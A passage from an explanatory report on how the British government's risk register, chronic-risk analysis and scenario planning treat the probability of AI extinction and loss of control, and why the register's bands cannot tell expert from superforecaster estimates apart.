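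These bands would barely separate the two sides of the dispute over AI extinction. If we spread the AI experts' 3% evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.2% every five years, on the border of the lowest band, while the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.03%, inside it. The lowest band has no lower limit, so risks of one in a thousand and one in a billion get the same score. The register also uses "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which leave out highly unlikely extremes. That suits planners who need to stock hospitals, but it makes the register a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

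The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency, and assesses such risks by a different method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including the effects of AI. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government's separate AI risk register includes such scenarios, but he didn't say how likely they are.

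Governments can also test policies against several possible futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes five that the Government Office for Science published for this purpose. They range from slower progress than expected to rapid progress that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". Officials can see which scenarios would make a policy fail without assigning a probability to any of them. But if a cheap policy fails in only one of the five and a safer policy costs far more, ministers can't choose between them without some view of how likely that one scenario is.
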